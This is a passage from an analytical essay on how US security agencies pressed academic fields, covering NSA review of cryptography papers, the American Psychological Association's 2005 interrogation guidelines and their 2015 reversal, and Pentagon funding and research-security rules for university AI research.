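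A new condition of the grant required Adleman to report any results that might need classification and to hold back publication for up to 60 days while the government reviewed them. MIT objected to this wording before accepting Rivest's grant, saying it conflicted with university policy. It also thought the condition unnecessary, since it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides agreed on different wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981. MIT evidently had little objection to the NSA seeing a paper early, as long as the agency could not stop publication.

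### Inman's appeals and the Study Group

Inman became director in the summer of 1977, and the Meyer letter was dated his first day. He went to California to find out why academics cared about ciphers, since he thought the only private buyers were drug dealers. The academics told him that businesses would soon need to protect their computers and that the government would not do it for them.

An internal panel gave Inman three options: do nothing, seek a law, or try voluntary arrangements. He first sought a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules. He also broke with the agency's policy of public silence, giving an interview to *Science* in October 1978 and a public speech the following January. He argued that uncontrolled publication put national security at risk, and he asked academics for a dialogue. He also said that the government should have to justify any restriction and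 that courts should review it.

In the Copenhagen School's terms, this was a securitising move, and it failed to persuade Congress, the audience that could have passed a law. The declassified history calls the agency's bill "dead on arrival". Congress wanted to remove Pentagon restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration was wary of anything that might affect individual rights or academic freedom.

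The academics accepted the invitation to talk. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from the NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators, the NSA's general counsel and Davida. The chairman, Werner Baum, had been chancellor of Davida's university at the time of the secrecy order.

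None of the academics had a security clearance, so they could not examine the evidence that publication was dangerous. They agreed to assume, for the sake of argument, that it was. The agency proposed a law covering cryptographic information "likely to have a discernible adverse impact on the national security", enforced by prepublication review or by criminal penalties after publication. The group rejected this, partly because it felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary and partly because it thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

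In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a trial of voluntary prepublication review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to journals. The agency would return the manuscripts promptly and explain any changes it wanted as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Even after an appeal, neither the author nor the journal would have to comply. Physicists had accepted firmer restrictions from their own colleagues in 1940, when they feared a German bomb.

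Davida was the only member to dissent. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research in cryptography from knowledge useful in real systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His fear of compulsion was reasonable, since the agency had wanted it from the start, but it did not come true for academic papers.

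### What became of voluntary review

Accounts differ on whether researchers used the system. Wallerstein reported in 1982 that it had handled about 46 papers, and that the agency had found security problems in two and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce wrote in 1984 that the system had failed and that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

Pierce took that phrase from a 1982 book, so his evidence was no more recent than Wallerstein's. The field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 was a substantial share of its output. Some of the 46 may have been MIT papers that the agency would have received anyway. Researchers seem to have taken part, but many probably gave up very little by doing so.

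The agency was also dissatisfied with the voluntary system. It worried that a researcher might publish a "blockbuster" paper, a radical breakthrough, without showing it to anyone in government. The system was weakest against such papers because researchers with a breakthrough have the most to gain from publishing quickly.

The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that the review was still in effect, that the NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there appeared to be no lasting chill on academic research. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system "fell apart" after about a decade as uses for cryptography multiplied. Both may be right if the procedure remained in place after most authors stopped using it.

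### Why the cryptographers kept publishing

The NSA's weak legal position probably mattered most. The arms regulations were its only likely tool for restricting a talk or paper by someone with no government contract. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the President's science adviser that using them to restrain cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists was unconstitutional. The opinion was not binding, the NSA disagreed with it, and researchers did not learn of it until a congressional subcommittee released it in 1980.

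But even a law of doubtful validity can work as a threat if nobody is prepared to go to court. Pierce reports that in August 1982 three government departments threatened to enforce the same regulations against an optical engineering conference in San Diego and forced the withdrawal of more than 100 unclassified papers. Hellman could defy the government in 1977 because Stanford had promised to defend him and the IEEE had refused to cancel.

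It also helped that the NSA did not pay the researchers. Unlike experimental physicists in the 1950s, Adleman could turn down the defence agencies' money and still get a grant. Cryptographers also needed little expensive equipment, so losing a grant would have hurt them less.

Press attention hurt the agency when it used these methods. Hellman recalled that newspapers sided with the researchers because both had an interest in the freedom to publish. The best example is the Davida case, in which the government withdrew its secrecy order within about two months, although that order would have been hard to defend even without publicity.

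Commercial demand gave the researchers a security argument. Hellman had told Schwartz that poor commercial ciphers were "an internal national security threat", and officials worried that foreign agents might cause economic chaos by tampering with data. By the early 1980s American banks were moving about $400 billion a day by computer. *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography* (Walling, Parker and Wood, 1981), a study for the Commerce Department, found that more than two dozen firms sold cipher equipment, and recommended that the government avoid using the arms regulations against scientific talks and papers. The study was unclassified and left the threat to intelligence work largely unexamined, so its advice rests mainly on the benefits of openness. The market was still small, with American exports of cipher devices worth only $1.8 million in 1979, so the prospect of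 commercial demand probably mattered more at that stage than any money or lobbying it produced.

Inman's willingness to bargain made the settlement friendlier, but he turned to voluntary review only after failing to get a law passed. A law would have given him less reason to bargain.

### Whether the feared harm occurred

Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the damage was smaller than he had expected. Strong ciphers became available, he said, but for a long time hardly anyone outside governments wanted them, so foreign communications stayed more readable than the agency had predicted. Hellman added that people who do use strong ciphers often make mistakes that an intelligence agency can exploit.

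Inman's admission that his own forecast had been too pessimistic makes his account more credible, but outsiders cannot check it because the evidence is secret. He had also told Congress in 1980 that its intelligence committee had seen documented cases, which he could not describe in public, where American publications caused the agency to lose information. Some harm may therefore have occurred, even if the worst he forecast did not.

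Years later, Inman had come to agree with much of Hellman's view. Asked what he would do differently, he said he would have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could provide ciphers to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of part of the F-35 fighter's designs as an example of the harm weak commercial security can cause.

Hellman came to distrust his own motives after watching a documentary about the Manhattan Project scientists who kept working after Germany's defeat. He concluded that he too had decided what he wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He still thought he would have done most of it again.

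The small amount of harm does not prove that open publication was safe, because in those years the agency was also working to keep strong ciphers out of widely used products. Its success may be one reason foreign governments' messages stayed readable.

### Standards, grants and export licences

The agency had more influence over technical standards than over papers. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher developed by IBM, for unclassified government use and recommended it to business. Anyone can break such a cipher by trying every possible key, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work.

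IBM's original design had a 128-bit key, according to the National Research Council. According to the declassified history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the NSA wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48 and compromised with IBM on 56. These accounts are compatible if IBM had already come down to 64. The compromise made searching every possible key 256 times easier than it would have been with 64 bits. Hellman and Diffie campaigned publicly for a longer key, without success.

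The agency weakened the cipher in some ways but appears to have strengthened it against an attack that few people outside government then knew about. Inman later said the aim had been to protect individuals and companies from their competitors but not from a country determined to break the code.

That differs from what Inman said in 1979, when he called the charge that the agency had intervened to weaken the standard "totally false". A year earlier, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* had reported that the agency convinced IBM that a shorter key was sufficient. It also found that the agency had not tampered with the design, and Inman seems to have relied on this second finding.

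Businesses adopted the standard widely, and by 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it. The agency then announced that it would stop endorsing such products after 1988 and promote classified designs instead. This alarmed the banks, which faced the cost of replacing their equipment. Partly in response, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which gave the Bureau (soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology) responsibility for unclassified standards and left the NSA with an advisory role.

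In 1993, after AT&T announced an encrypted telephone, the White House proposed a standard based on the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher. The system stored a copy of each decryption key so that the police could recover it for a wiretap. The National Institute of Standards and Technology received written comments that were nearly all hostile, but it adopted the standard for voluntary use in 1994.

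The agency's influence on grants is harder to judge. According to the agency's internal history, reviewers had approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA because his proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Inman also got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funders often do not have to explain a rejection, so the agency may have prevented some research without leaving a public record.

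The government could enforce export controls without researchers' cooperation. In the mid-1990s most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were still on the State Department's munitions list, and the NSA advised on licences. An American company usually needed an arms-export licence to sell a product containing a strong cipher abroad, even though an American professor could publish the same cipher for anyone in the world to read.

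## The American Psychological Association and military interrogation

Most cryptographers gave up very little when the National Security Agency pressed them to accept limits on publication. The American Psychological Association, the main professional body for psychologists in the United States, accommodated the Defense Department under much less pressure. In 2005 it adopted ethical guidelines on interrogation that suited the department, which had no authority over the association's ethics and had not ordered it to act. The association's members took ten years to reverse the policy.

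Most of what outsiders know about the Association's role in military interrogation comes from *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter and colleagues, 2015), a report by lawyers whom the Association hired to investigate its own conduct. Several of the people the lawyers criticised say the report is badly wrong, and sued over it in 2017.

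### The ethics code and the 2002 change

The Association's ethics code governs how its more than 120,000 members behave as psychologists. It covers matters such as confidentiality and when researchers may deceive the people they study, and the Association can discipline members who break it. The code does not bind the armed forces. But if the Association had declared it unethical to advise interrogators, military psychologists who did so would have been in an awkward position.

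In 2002 the Association revised Standard 1.02, which deals with conflicts between its ethics code and the law. Psychologists still had to try to resolve such a conflict, but if that failed, they could obey the law or a superior's order without breaking the code. Critics called this the "Nuremberg defense", after the Nazi defendants who pleaded that they had only followed orders.

The change probably had nothing to do with terrorism, although its date looks suspicious. According to Psychiatric News, the provision was originally meant to protect practitioners in cases involving issues such as confidentiality and child custody. Hoffman and colleagues found that the important changes to the wording came before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Someone raised the Nuremberg problem during the revision, but the Association's officials failed to follow it up. As a result, a rule that made sense for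 therapists facing court orders also covered psychologists at military prisons.

In the 1990s the Association's leaders also decided that its disciplinary system had been too aggressive towards psychologists. Stephen Behnke, a psychologist and lawyer, became ethics director in 2000 with the job of educating members more and punishing them less. The number of disciplinary cases fell sharply.

### Choosing the task force

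After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques" such as waterboarding and sleep deprivation. The Secretary of Defense authorised similar techniques, except waterboarding, for the military. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2002 that inflicting pain was torture only if the pain was as severe as that of organ failure or death. Much of this was public by June 2005. The New York Times had reported on 30 November 2004 that the Red Cross had alleged that psychologists at the Guantánamo Bay prison took part in coercion "tantamount to torture".

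Within days the Association's leaders were discussing how to respond. Gerald Koocher, the president-elect, suggested a task force, partly because one of the Association's divisions might otherwise propose a resolution unfavorable to military psychologists.

The staff recommended ten members, four of whom worked for the military or the Defense Department. The board set this list aside and asked for nominations. It received 111, about 70 per cent of them from outside the military and government. Ten names drawn at random would have included about three people from the military or government, but the selection committee, made up of Behnke and three of the Association's leaders, chose six.

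The day before the committee met in March 2005, Behnke received a strongly worded letter from Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo. In it, she named five of the six military psychologists the committee later chose. Her letter and the binder of nominations were the only documents the committee had. She had already insisted that the task force include Morgan Banks, the command psychologist of the Army Special Operations Command, who was not a member of the Association.

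Dunivin was married to Russ Newman, who ran the Association's most influential department. Newman attended the task force as an observer and argued forcefully for the outcome he wanted. Several of the Association's leaders knew about the marriage, but none disclosed the conflict of interest.

The military side had six of the task force's nine votes. The other three voting members came from outside the military, and the chair had no vote.

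### How the guidelines came about

Banks and Dunivin had already drafted a military policy on psychologists in interrogations, which required interrogation to be "safe, legal, ethical and effective". Banks proposed this formula on the task force's mailing list before the members met. The chair, Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter, then recommended it in an email that Behnke had written for her. Both admitted to the investigators that he wrote virtually all her messages to the list. Hoffman and colleagues say that Banks took the formula to permit stress positions and sleep deprivation in some circumstances.

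The task force met from 24 to 26 June 2005. Michael Wessells, a Columbia University professor who worked on protecting children in war zones, tried twice to tighten the guidelines. He first asked his colleagues to adopt the definitions in the Geneva Conventions and other international agreements, because the US government had defined torture so narrowly. The military members answered that they could not take a public position against their own government. Their position was understandable given their jobs, but the Association was not part of the government. Koocher still opposed the idea and called international law a "distraction".

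Wessells then asked for a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable techniques. Behnke drafted a rule barring psychologists from advising on techniques that caused psychological distress, except for a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. Since these detainees were usually questioned to prevent attacks, the exception would have covered most interrogations. Banks objected even to this rule and handwrote a replacement, in which he asked psychologists to be "mindful" that a detainee might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

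Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist and one of the military members, also disliked the vagueness. He thought guidelines without specific limits would achieve little, though he would have set very different limits from Wessells. He stopped arguing when he saw that the Association's leaders would not insist on specific limits. The military majority therefore cannot fully explain the vague wording, because the leaders wanted it too.

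Wessells and the two other outsiders, Jean Maria Arrigo and Nina Thomas, eventually accepted the text. Behnke had promised them a casebook of concrete examples, and Wessells remembers him saying it would take four to six months. The Association never produced the casebook, and Wessells resigned from the task force in January 2006.

Less than a week after the meeting, the board used an emergency procedure to adopt the 12 guidelines as official policy. The guidelines allowed psychologists to advise interrogators but barred them from taking part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, without defining those terms. The Association told the public that the guidelines set "strict ethical boundaries".

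### What the inquiry found about motive

The Association hired David Hoffman, a former federal prosecutor, in November 2014. In just under eight months, his team of six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. The best evidence was a large collection of old emails that the Association's staff happened to have kept, because they were written at the time. But Hoffman could not compel anyone to testify and had no security clearance, so he learned much more about the Association's side than the Department's.

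He and his colleagues concluded that Association officials, chiefly Behnke, had "colluded" with Defense Department officials to produce guidelines that restricted the Department no more than its own rules did. The main motive was to "curry favor" with the Department, but the officials also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. The investigators found many emails about public relations and influence with the Department, but very little discussion of what the right ethical position was.

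The Association had good reasons to please the Department of Defense. The Department was one of the largest employers of psychologists and gave them many millions of dollars in grants and contracts. It had also run a project that trained psychologists to prescribe psychiatric drugs. In 2005 the Department was deciding how psychologists and psychiatrists could take part in interrogations, and the Association's officials did not want psychologists to lose the leading role to psychiatrists. They celebrated when the eventual policy gave psychologists a very prominent role.

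About 7 per cent of the Association's 122,500 members, or roughly 8,600 people, worked with or for the Department, according to Psychiatric News. The guidelines directly affected many of their jobs, while most other members had no particular reason to follow the subject and could not read the emails. This may help explain why the Association made such a large concession for what seems a small constituency.

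Refusing would probably have done the Association little harm. Hoffman and colleagues thought that stricter guidelines might have led the Department to hire fewer psychologists or give them a smaller part in interrogations, but they describe no threat from the Department. The Association had also defied the Department before, refusing to print military advertisements from 1991 to 2004 because the armed forces discriminated against gay men and lesbians. This disappointed many military psychologists but did the Association no obvious harm. Its later conduct counts as acquiescence on Oliver's scale, except that its own officials helped to write the demand.

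In some respects the inquiry was less harsh than the Association's critics had been. It found no evidence that officials knew of the enhanced interrogation programme, though they had strong reasons to suspect abuse and deliberately avoided finding out. The evidence suggests that they did not much care whether abuse was taking place. Physicians for Human Rights, a campaign group, goes further than the evidence when it reads the inquiry as showing that the Association wrote policies "designed to permit detainee torture".

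Behnke and Banks gave the investigators a more creditable reason for involving psychologists. They said that interrogators with complete control over a prisoner tend to become harsher over time, and that a psychologist in the room can notice this and stop it. Hoffman and colleagues replied that psychologists were also expected under the guidelines to help make interrogations effective, and that one person can hardly do both jobs under pressure to produce intelligence. If the detainee's safety had been the only aim, the task force could have limited psychologists to protecting it. This is a good answer, though Behnke and Banks may still have believed their own argument.

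### The reply and the lawsuit

Banks, Dunivin, Newman and Larry James, an Army psychologist who had also sat on the task force, published a detailed reply in October 2015. *The Hoffman Report*, a page by the Society for Military Psychology, a division of the Association, quotes them as calling the inquiry's report a "rhetoric-laden prosecutorial brief". Their most serious complaint was that it omitted "very restrictive" Defense Department guidelines, which in 2005 already governed military interrogations in Iraq, in Afghanistan and at Guantánamo.

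If they are right, the omission is important, because ethical guidelines that match strict military rules are not loose, and the Association would have had less reason to add restrictions of its own. Hoffman and colleagues had written that the Department's guidance at the time did not prohibit stress positions or sleep deprivation. By April 2016 the Association had rehired Hoffman to consider whether particular Department policies affected his conclusions. He was therefore reviewing his own work, and several former chairs of the Association's ethics committee objected.

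The complaint still does not rebut much of the inquiry's account. It does not explain why the selection committee chose so many military members or why Behnke was writing the chair's emails. Strict military rules are also not a good substitute for a profession's own ethics, because the military can relax them whenever it likes.

The four critics and Behnke were the original plaintiffs in a defamation suit against the Association, Hoffman and his law firm (American Psychological Association, 2024, a court brief). The trial court dismissed the case under a District of Columbia law that protects people who speak on public issues from meritless lawsuits. In November 2025 the full appeals court unanimously upheld that law in *Banks v. Hoffman* (Deahl, 2026) and returned the case to a smaller panel of judges.

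On 15 May 2026 the panel reversed the dismissal and sent the case back so the two sides could gather evidence. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, says the panel's decision rested on a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists, which a reasonable juror might read as contradicting the inquiry. The Committee argues that choosing one rational reading of an ambiguous document is not defamation of a public official, even if the reading is mistaken. In June the Committee and TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, urged the full court to rehear the case.

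Nine years after the suit began, the courts had still not decided whether the inquiry was accurate, and they may never do so. If the judges treat the military psychologists as public officials, the plaintiffs will have to prove that Hoffman knew his statements were false or seriously doubted them. Hoffman could therefore win on that point even if he was wrong about the guidelines.

### Why the psychiatrists took another course

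The American Psychiatric Association dealt with the same Defense Department during the same war. In 2005 its president, Steven Sharfstein, visited Guantánamo with Ronald Levant, the president of the American Psychological Association. After they returned, they had a long discussion with military officials. Sharfstein recalled Levant saying that psychologists could be directly involved in interrogations as long as there was no torture. Sharfstein said it was "ethically problematic" for physicians to take part.

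The American Psychiatric Association's trustees issued a strong statement against psychiatrists' participation in interrogation. Scientific American's *Keep Psychologists out of Interrogations at the Next Guantanamo* (2015) says that the psychiatric association and the American Medical Association both adopted policies against physicians being present at national-security interrogations.

Psychiatric News, the psychiatrists' own newspaper, attributes the difference to medicine's duty to do no harm. This is probably part of the explanation, but psychologists claimed the same duty, and they also had more to gain. Psychiatrists were the established profession and could legally prescribe drugs, a power that psychologists wanted and mostly lacked. The Department had already helped psychologists towards that power and was now offering them a field in which they could outrank psychiatrists. If psychiatrists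 withdrew from interrogation, psychologists would become more useful to the Department.

The comparison is unusually close because both associations were responding to the same events in the same year. The psychiatrists' leaders said no, which suggests that the security mission did not dictate the psychologists' answer.

### How the members reversed the policy

Some members objected from the start. Between 2005 and 2008 they repeatedly asked the Council of Representatives, which votes on the Association's policies, to keep psychologists out of interrogations at Guantánamo and similar sites. According to Hoffman and colleagues, Behnke worked secretly with Defense Department officials to defeat these resolutions. He regularly cleared the Association's positions and public statements with Banks. He also worked as a contractor for the Department, helping to train psychologists who assisted with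 interrogations.

Arrigo went public with her objections and put the task force's papers in an archive at the University of Colorado. Koocher responded by attacking her character, writing of her "personal biases" and "troubled upbringing". Arrigo had told the task force that her father took part in torture for the CIA's wartime predecessor.

In 2008 the objectors bypassed the Council and won a referendum of the whole membership. It barred psychologists from working at detention sites that violated international law, unless they worked for the detainees or for an independent human-rights body. The Association still had no general ban on psychologists taking part in national-security interrogations.

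The dispute changed when outsiders obtained private emails left by Scott Gerwehr, a deceased analyst who had worked for the CIA as a contractor. The journalist James Risen used them in a book, and three longstanding critics, Stephen Soldz, Steven Reisner and Nathaniel Raymond, used them in their own report. The Association's board commissioned the inquiry in response to Risen's book.

Hoffman delivered his report on 2 July 2015. The Association ended Behnke's contract that month and announced the retirement of its chief executive and his deputy. On 7 August the Council voted 157 to 1 to prohibit psychologists from participating in national-security interrogations. The reversal came five weeks after Hoffman's report and just over ten years after the board's emergency vote.

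That contrast suggests that the policy had survived more because of secrecy than because members supported it. But a near-unanimous vote during a scandal is not a reliable measure of opinion. The ban also required less of the profession in 2015 than it would have in 2005, when the Department was still deciding whom to employ.

In January 2016, the Department asked the Association to consider several objections to the ban. Military psychologists also opposed the ban, saying it kept them from doing work that protected the country. The Council's vote had changed the Association's policy but not the ethics code, so by April 2016 the Association was consulting its members on an amendment that would let it enforce the ban.

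## University AI research: military funding and research-security rules

The psychologists' association courted the Defense Department partly to help its members' careers. University AI researchers have had a longer and more direct relationship with the department, which has paid for much of their work since the 1960s. In recent years the US government has also tried to control whom they work with abroad.

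*Securitizing the University* (Jamshidi 2025) distinguishes two roles that universities play in national security. A university is a participant when it furthers the government's security aims, willingly or not, for example by creating departments or hiring staff to suit them. It is an object when the government treats it as a source of danger, such as staff with "un-American" beliefs, or of opportunity, such as new weapons. Jamshidi writes mainly about the treatment of pro-Palestinian protesters since October 2023, and she strongly supports them, but her distinction also fits AI research, where universities often play both roles at once. In January 2025, for instance, President Trump ordered federal agencies to recommend ways for universities to monitor and report on their foreign students and staff. The order treated universities both as a possible source of danger and as participants in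 guarding against it.

### ARPA's open-ended grants

*Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (Widder, Gururaja and Suchman, 2024) describes the Defense Department as arguably the first major investor in AI. Much of the early money came from the department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). In 1962 ARPA hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run a new office for computing research. He picked groups he trusted, gave them large grants and mostly let them decide what to work on. MIT got about $2 million in 1963 for Project MAC, which developed ways for many people to share one computer and took in the university's AI group. ARPA also supported AI groups at Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University.

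The military wanted officers to get answers from computers faster than punched cards allowed, but it seldom required researchers to show that a particular project would serve that goal. Although researchers could refuse military funding without being punished, a large computer cost more than most universities could raise elsewhere.

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 limited the Pentagon to research with "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation", which made such generous funding harder to defend. Senator Mike Mansfield wanted universities to depend less on the military and expected civilian agencies to take over the basic research. Congress softened the wording a year later, but by then ARPA's managers had begun asking what each project was for.

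In 1971 the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) set speech researchers the goal of building a machine that could understand sentences drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary. A Carnegie Mellon system met the goal in 1976, but the agency did not fund a next stage. The Mansfield Amendment was not the only cause of the agency's new emphasis on practical goals, since George Heilmeier, its director from 1975, would probably have demanded them anyway. Still, a law meant to reduce the military's influence on universities seems to have made the AI research it still funded there more military in purpose.

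### Strategic Computing and its critics

In October 1983 DARPA announced a programme called Strategic Computing. The agency planned to spend about $600 million over five years, and eventually spent about $1 billion over ten. The United States was rearming, and Japan had recently begun a national project to build AI computers, so the programme's supporters could appeal to both military and economic rivalry.

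DARPA organised the work around three demonstrations, one for each service. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" (software to advise a fighter pilot in combat), and the Navy a system to help the commander of an aircraft-carrier group manage a battle. DARPA's managers expected these demonstrations to drive progress in the underlying research on chips, vision, speech and reasoning, much of which universities would do. Licklider had let good researchers choose their problems, but a university group working on computer vision was now expected to produce results for the Army's vehicle.

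The best-organised objectors belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group that began in 1981 among researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory who feared nuclear war. In 1984 three members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published an assessment of the programme. They argued, mainly on technical grounds, that any computer system may act wrongly in a situation its designers did not foresee, that AI does not remove this limit, and that war is full of such situations. They therefore opposed using AI for decisions that could lead to catastrophe, and warned that the programme would give politicians and the public a false sense of security. Members also worried about how much of computer science the military was paying for.

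The campaign did not stop the programme. Xerox paid the salaries of many early members, so they could speak freely but had no DARPA grants to refuse. Their technical doubts were partly borne out. The Army's vehicle could follow roads only at low speed, and DARPA cut back the AI work in the late 1980s. Carnegie Mellon's part of the vehicle research continued, though, and today's self-driving cars descend partly from it.

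### What the Pentagon asks for in its grant calls

Suchman returned to the subject four decades later as a co-author of Widder and colleagues' *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*. They started with 46,175 grant announcements from the government's public website. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department and discarded everything that was not a PDF, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. They used software to search these by keyword, sort passages by topic, and group announcements with nearly identical titles, which identified programmes that the department regularly re-issues. They then chose documents to read closely. They call their analysis indicative, so the size of the collection is little evidence that their examples are typical.

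Their main subject is the label "basic research". In its 2024 call for a faculty fellowship, the department defined basic research as study "without specific applications" in mind and asked for "blue sky" ideas. But the work also had to relate to "long-term national security needs", and the department hoped the fellowship would train students for the defence workforce. The Army Research Office asked historically Black colleges for basic research on laser sensing, and suggested the work could help target artillery.

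Widder and colleagues argue that the US Department of Defense's calls for basic research proposals enlist researchers. Applicants learn to think about problems as the department does, because proposals relevant to its aims are more likely to be funded. The word "basic" also gives them "moral wiggle room", letting them regard their work as unconnected to its use in war.

The documents support the first part of this argument well but the second part much less, because a grant call shows what an agency hoped to buy, not who won the money, what the winners did with it or how they felt about it. The idea of moral wiggle room comes from an earlier study by Widder and another researcher. The better evidence in the article itself concerns Carnegie Mellon. When its computing school debated the ethics of military funding, it distinguished between weapons and non-weapons research. It counted an autonomous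 tactical vehicle named Crusher as non-weapons research because the university had not built any weapons onto it.

The authors also found a recurring argument that they call "one small problem", in which officials praise a technique's successes, then cite a flaw that appears under realistic conditions to justify another round of funding. In a 2021 funding call, for example, officials credited reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results) with "dramatic success" at chess and Go, but doubted that it applied to practical problems. The authors think this is a rhetorical device, and it may be, but an honest research manager would also describe a method this way if it worked in games and had not yet worked anywhere else.

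### Did the money steer the field?

Defenders of military funding reply that it established AI as a university subject and often left researchers to choose their own topics. This seems largely right for the 1960s. Without ARPA, the early groups would have had fewer people and much worse computers, and the field might have pursued the same ideas more slowly.

The grant calls offer some support for this reply, as their critics acknowledge when they describe the enlistment as mutual. New AI techniques appeared in the calls shortly after they became prominent in academic research, so the Pentagon was often following the universities on methods. In 2017 and 2018 officials complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, and several calls forbade applicants to use it. Deep learning flourished anyway, partly because technology companies were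 paying for it, and the Pentagon had accepted it by the early 2020s.

AI's popularity then changed what the Pentagon wanted from other fields. In 2016, the neuroscience section of the faculty fellowship included research on helping soldiers cope with lack of sleep and recover from brain injuries. Over the following years, the Pentagon shifted most of that section to using the brain to inspire AI and connecting soldiers' brains to AI systems. Neuroscientists who needed the fellowship therefore had reason to change their research, even if AI researchers did not.

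Applicants can also change how they describe their work to suit military funders. Rohde (2026) recounts in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?* how the University of Michigan set aside $250,000 from a contract on battlefield surveillance for grants to its own professors. Psychologists presented their work on motivation and performance under stress as relevant to surveillance, and philosophers reworked their theories of logic to fit. Military funders called this "painting projects blue".

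Rohde believes that researchers who describe their projects to suit military sponsors end up pursuing those sponsors' questions. That is plausible over a career, but her Michigan examples show changes in how researchers described their work more clearly than changes in the work itself. She also quotes the historian Paul Edwards, who thought that agencies didn't need to direct research in detail as long as they pointed scientists towards "a general problem area". On this view, military funding could distort research even if no officer chose anyone's experiments.

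Funders can also change how a field measures progress. In earlier research, Gururaja and other colleagues found that the Defense Department had moved from patient funding to shared benchmarks, standard tests on which competing groups report their scores. This shift changed the course and culture of natural language processing research. Researchers could still choose their methods, but a method that scored badly was hard to defend.

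### How much defence money there is now

The military's present share of academic AI funding is hard to establish because the National Science Foundation's annual survey of university research spending has a category for computing but none for AI. Across all fields, the Defense Department supplied roughly 15 per cent of the federal money for university research in fiscal 2023, and the Energy Department about 4 per cent. Leading computing universities can depend far more on the Defense Department. Carnegie Mellon got 42 per cent of its research funding from the department, according to Widder and colleagues, though that figure probably includes the university's semi-autonomous units, which may do restricted work.

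The Pentagon requested $1.8 billion for AI research, development and testing in 2024, but most of its research and development money goes to work much closer to practical use than university research. Basic and applied research together make up less than 10 per cent of that spending, and basic research gets about a third as much as applied, or at most about 2.5 per cent of the total. Even this small share may fund a large part of a computer science department's doctoral students.

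Military funding has probably become harder to turn down. Rohde points to recent cuts at the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, the main civilian funders, which increase the pressure on researchers to fit their questions to the funding that remains. The White House's 2027 budget request would increase the nuclear weapons agency's funding by 12 per cent and cut funding for the Energy Department's civilian research.

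The government now justifies some of the remaining civilian science on security grounds. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, under which the Energy Department is to link its national laboratories' computers and data into a platform for AI-assisted research, with universities and companies as partners. The order compares the effort in "urgency and ambition" to the Manhattan Project and calls the platform the American Science and Security Platform. The mission's priorities, which include biotechnology, new materials and fusion energy, would be normal for a civilian funder. So far the security framing may have changed how the government justifies the research more than what it wants researchers to study. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission's eventual size depends on Congress.

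### Prosecutions, disclosure and the risk matrix

The government began to treat university research as a security risk on a large scale in November 2018, when the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors charged a number of academics, mostly with hiding Chinese posts or grants from US agencies and seldom with spying. They had Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, arrested in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. The official in charge said he had found no sign of bias in the prosecutions, but that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

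Most of the lasting changes came through administrative rules. Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33) in January 2021, in the last week of his first term, and the Biden administration kept it. Under the memorandum, researchers who apply for federal money must disclose their foreign posts and funding. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must run a research-security programme that covers areas such as foreign travel, computer security and staff training. In Jamshidi's terms, the government considered these universities objects of national security and made them participants by having them police themselves.

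The Defense Department has its own rules for fundamental research, which can be published openly, including a risk matrix it issued in 2023 and revised in 2025. Reviewers check whether the researchers on a proposal have belonged to foreign talent programmes, received certain foreign funding, shared patents with foreign bodies of concern, or had ties to organisations on US government lists. Depending on what they find and how recent it is, they can reject the proposal, ask for safeguards or let it through. For example, a researcher may have to give up a foreign post before the grant begins.

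There is a reasonable security case for research-security rules. Some Chinese talent programmes paid American professors for work they did not disclose, and a government that funds a laboratory is entitled to know who else does. Visitors who work alongside a research team also learn things they could not learn from its papers. In September 2025 the House of Representatives' committee on China reported finding about 1,400 papers from the previous two years in which Pentagon-funded research had Chinese partners. More than half involved institutions tied to China's defence research. The committee did not measure whether these partnerships caused harm, but it is hard to see why the Pentagon would want to fund many of them.

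### Whether the rules drove researchers away

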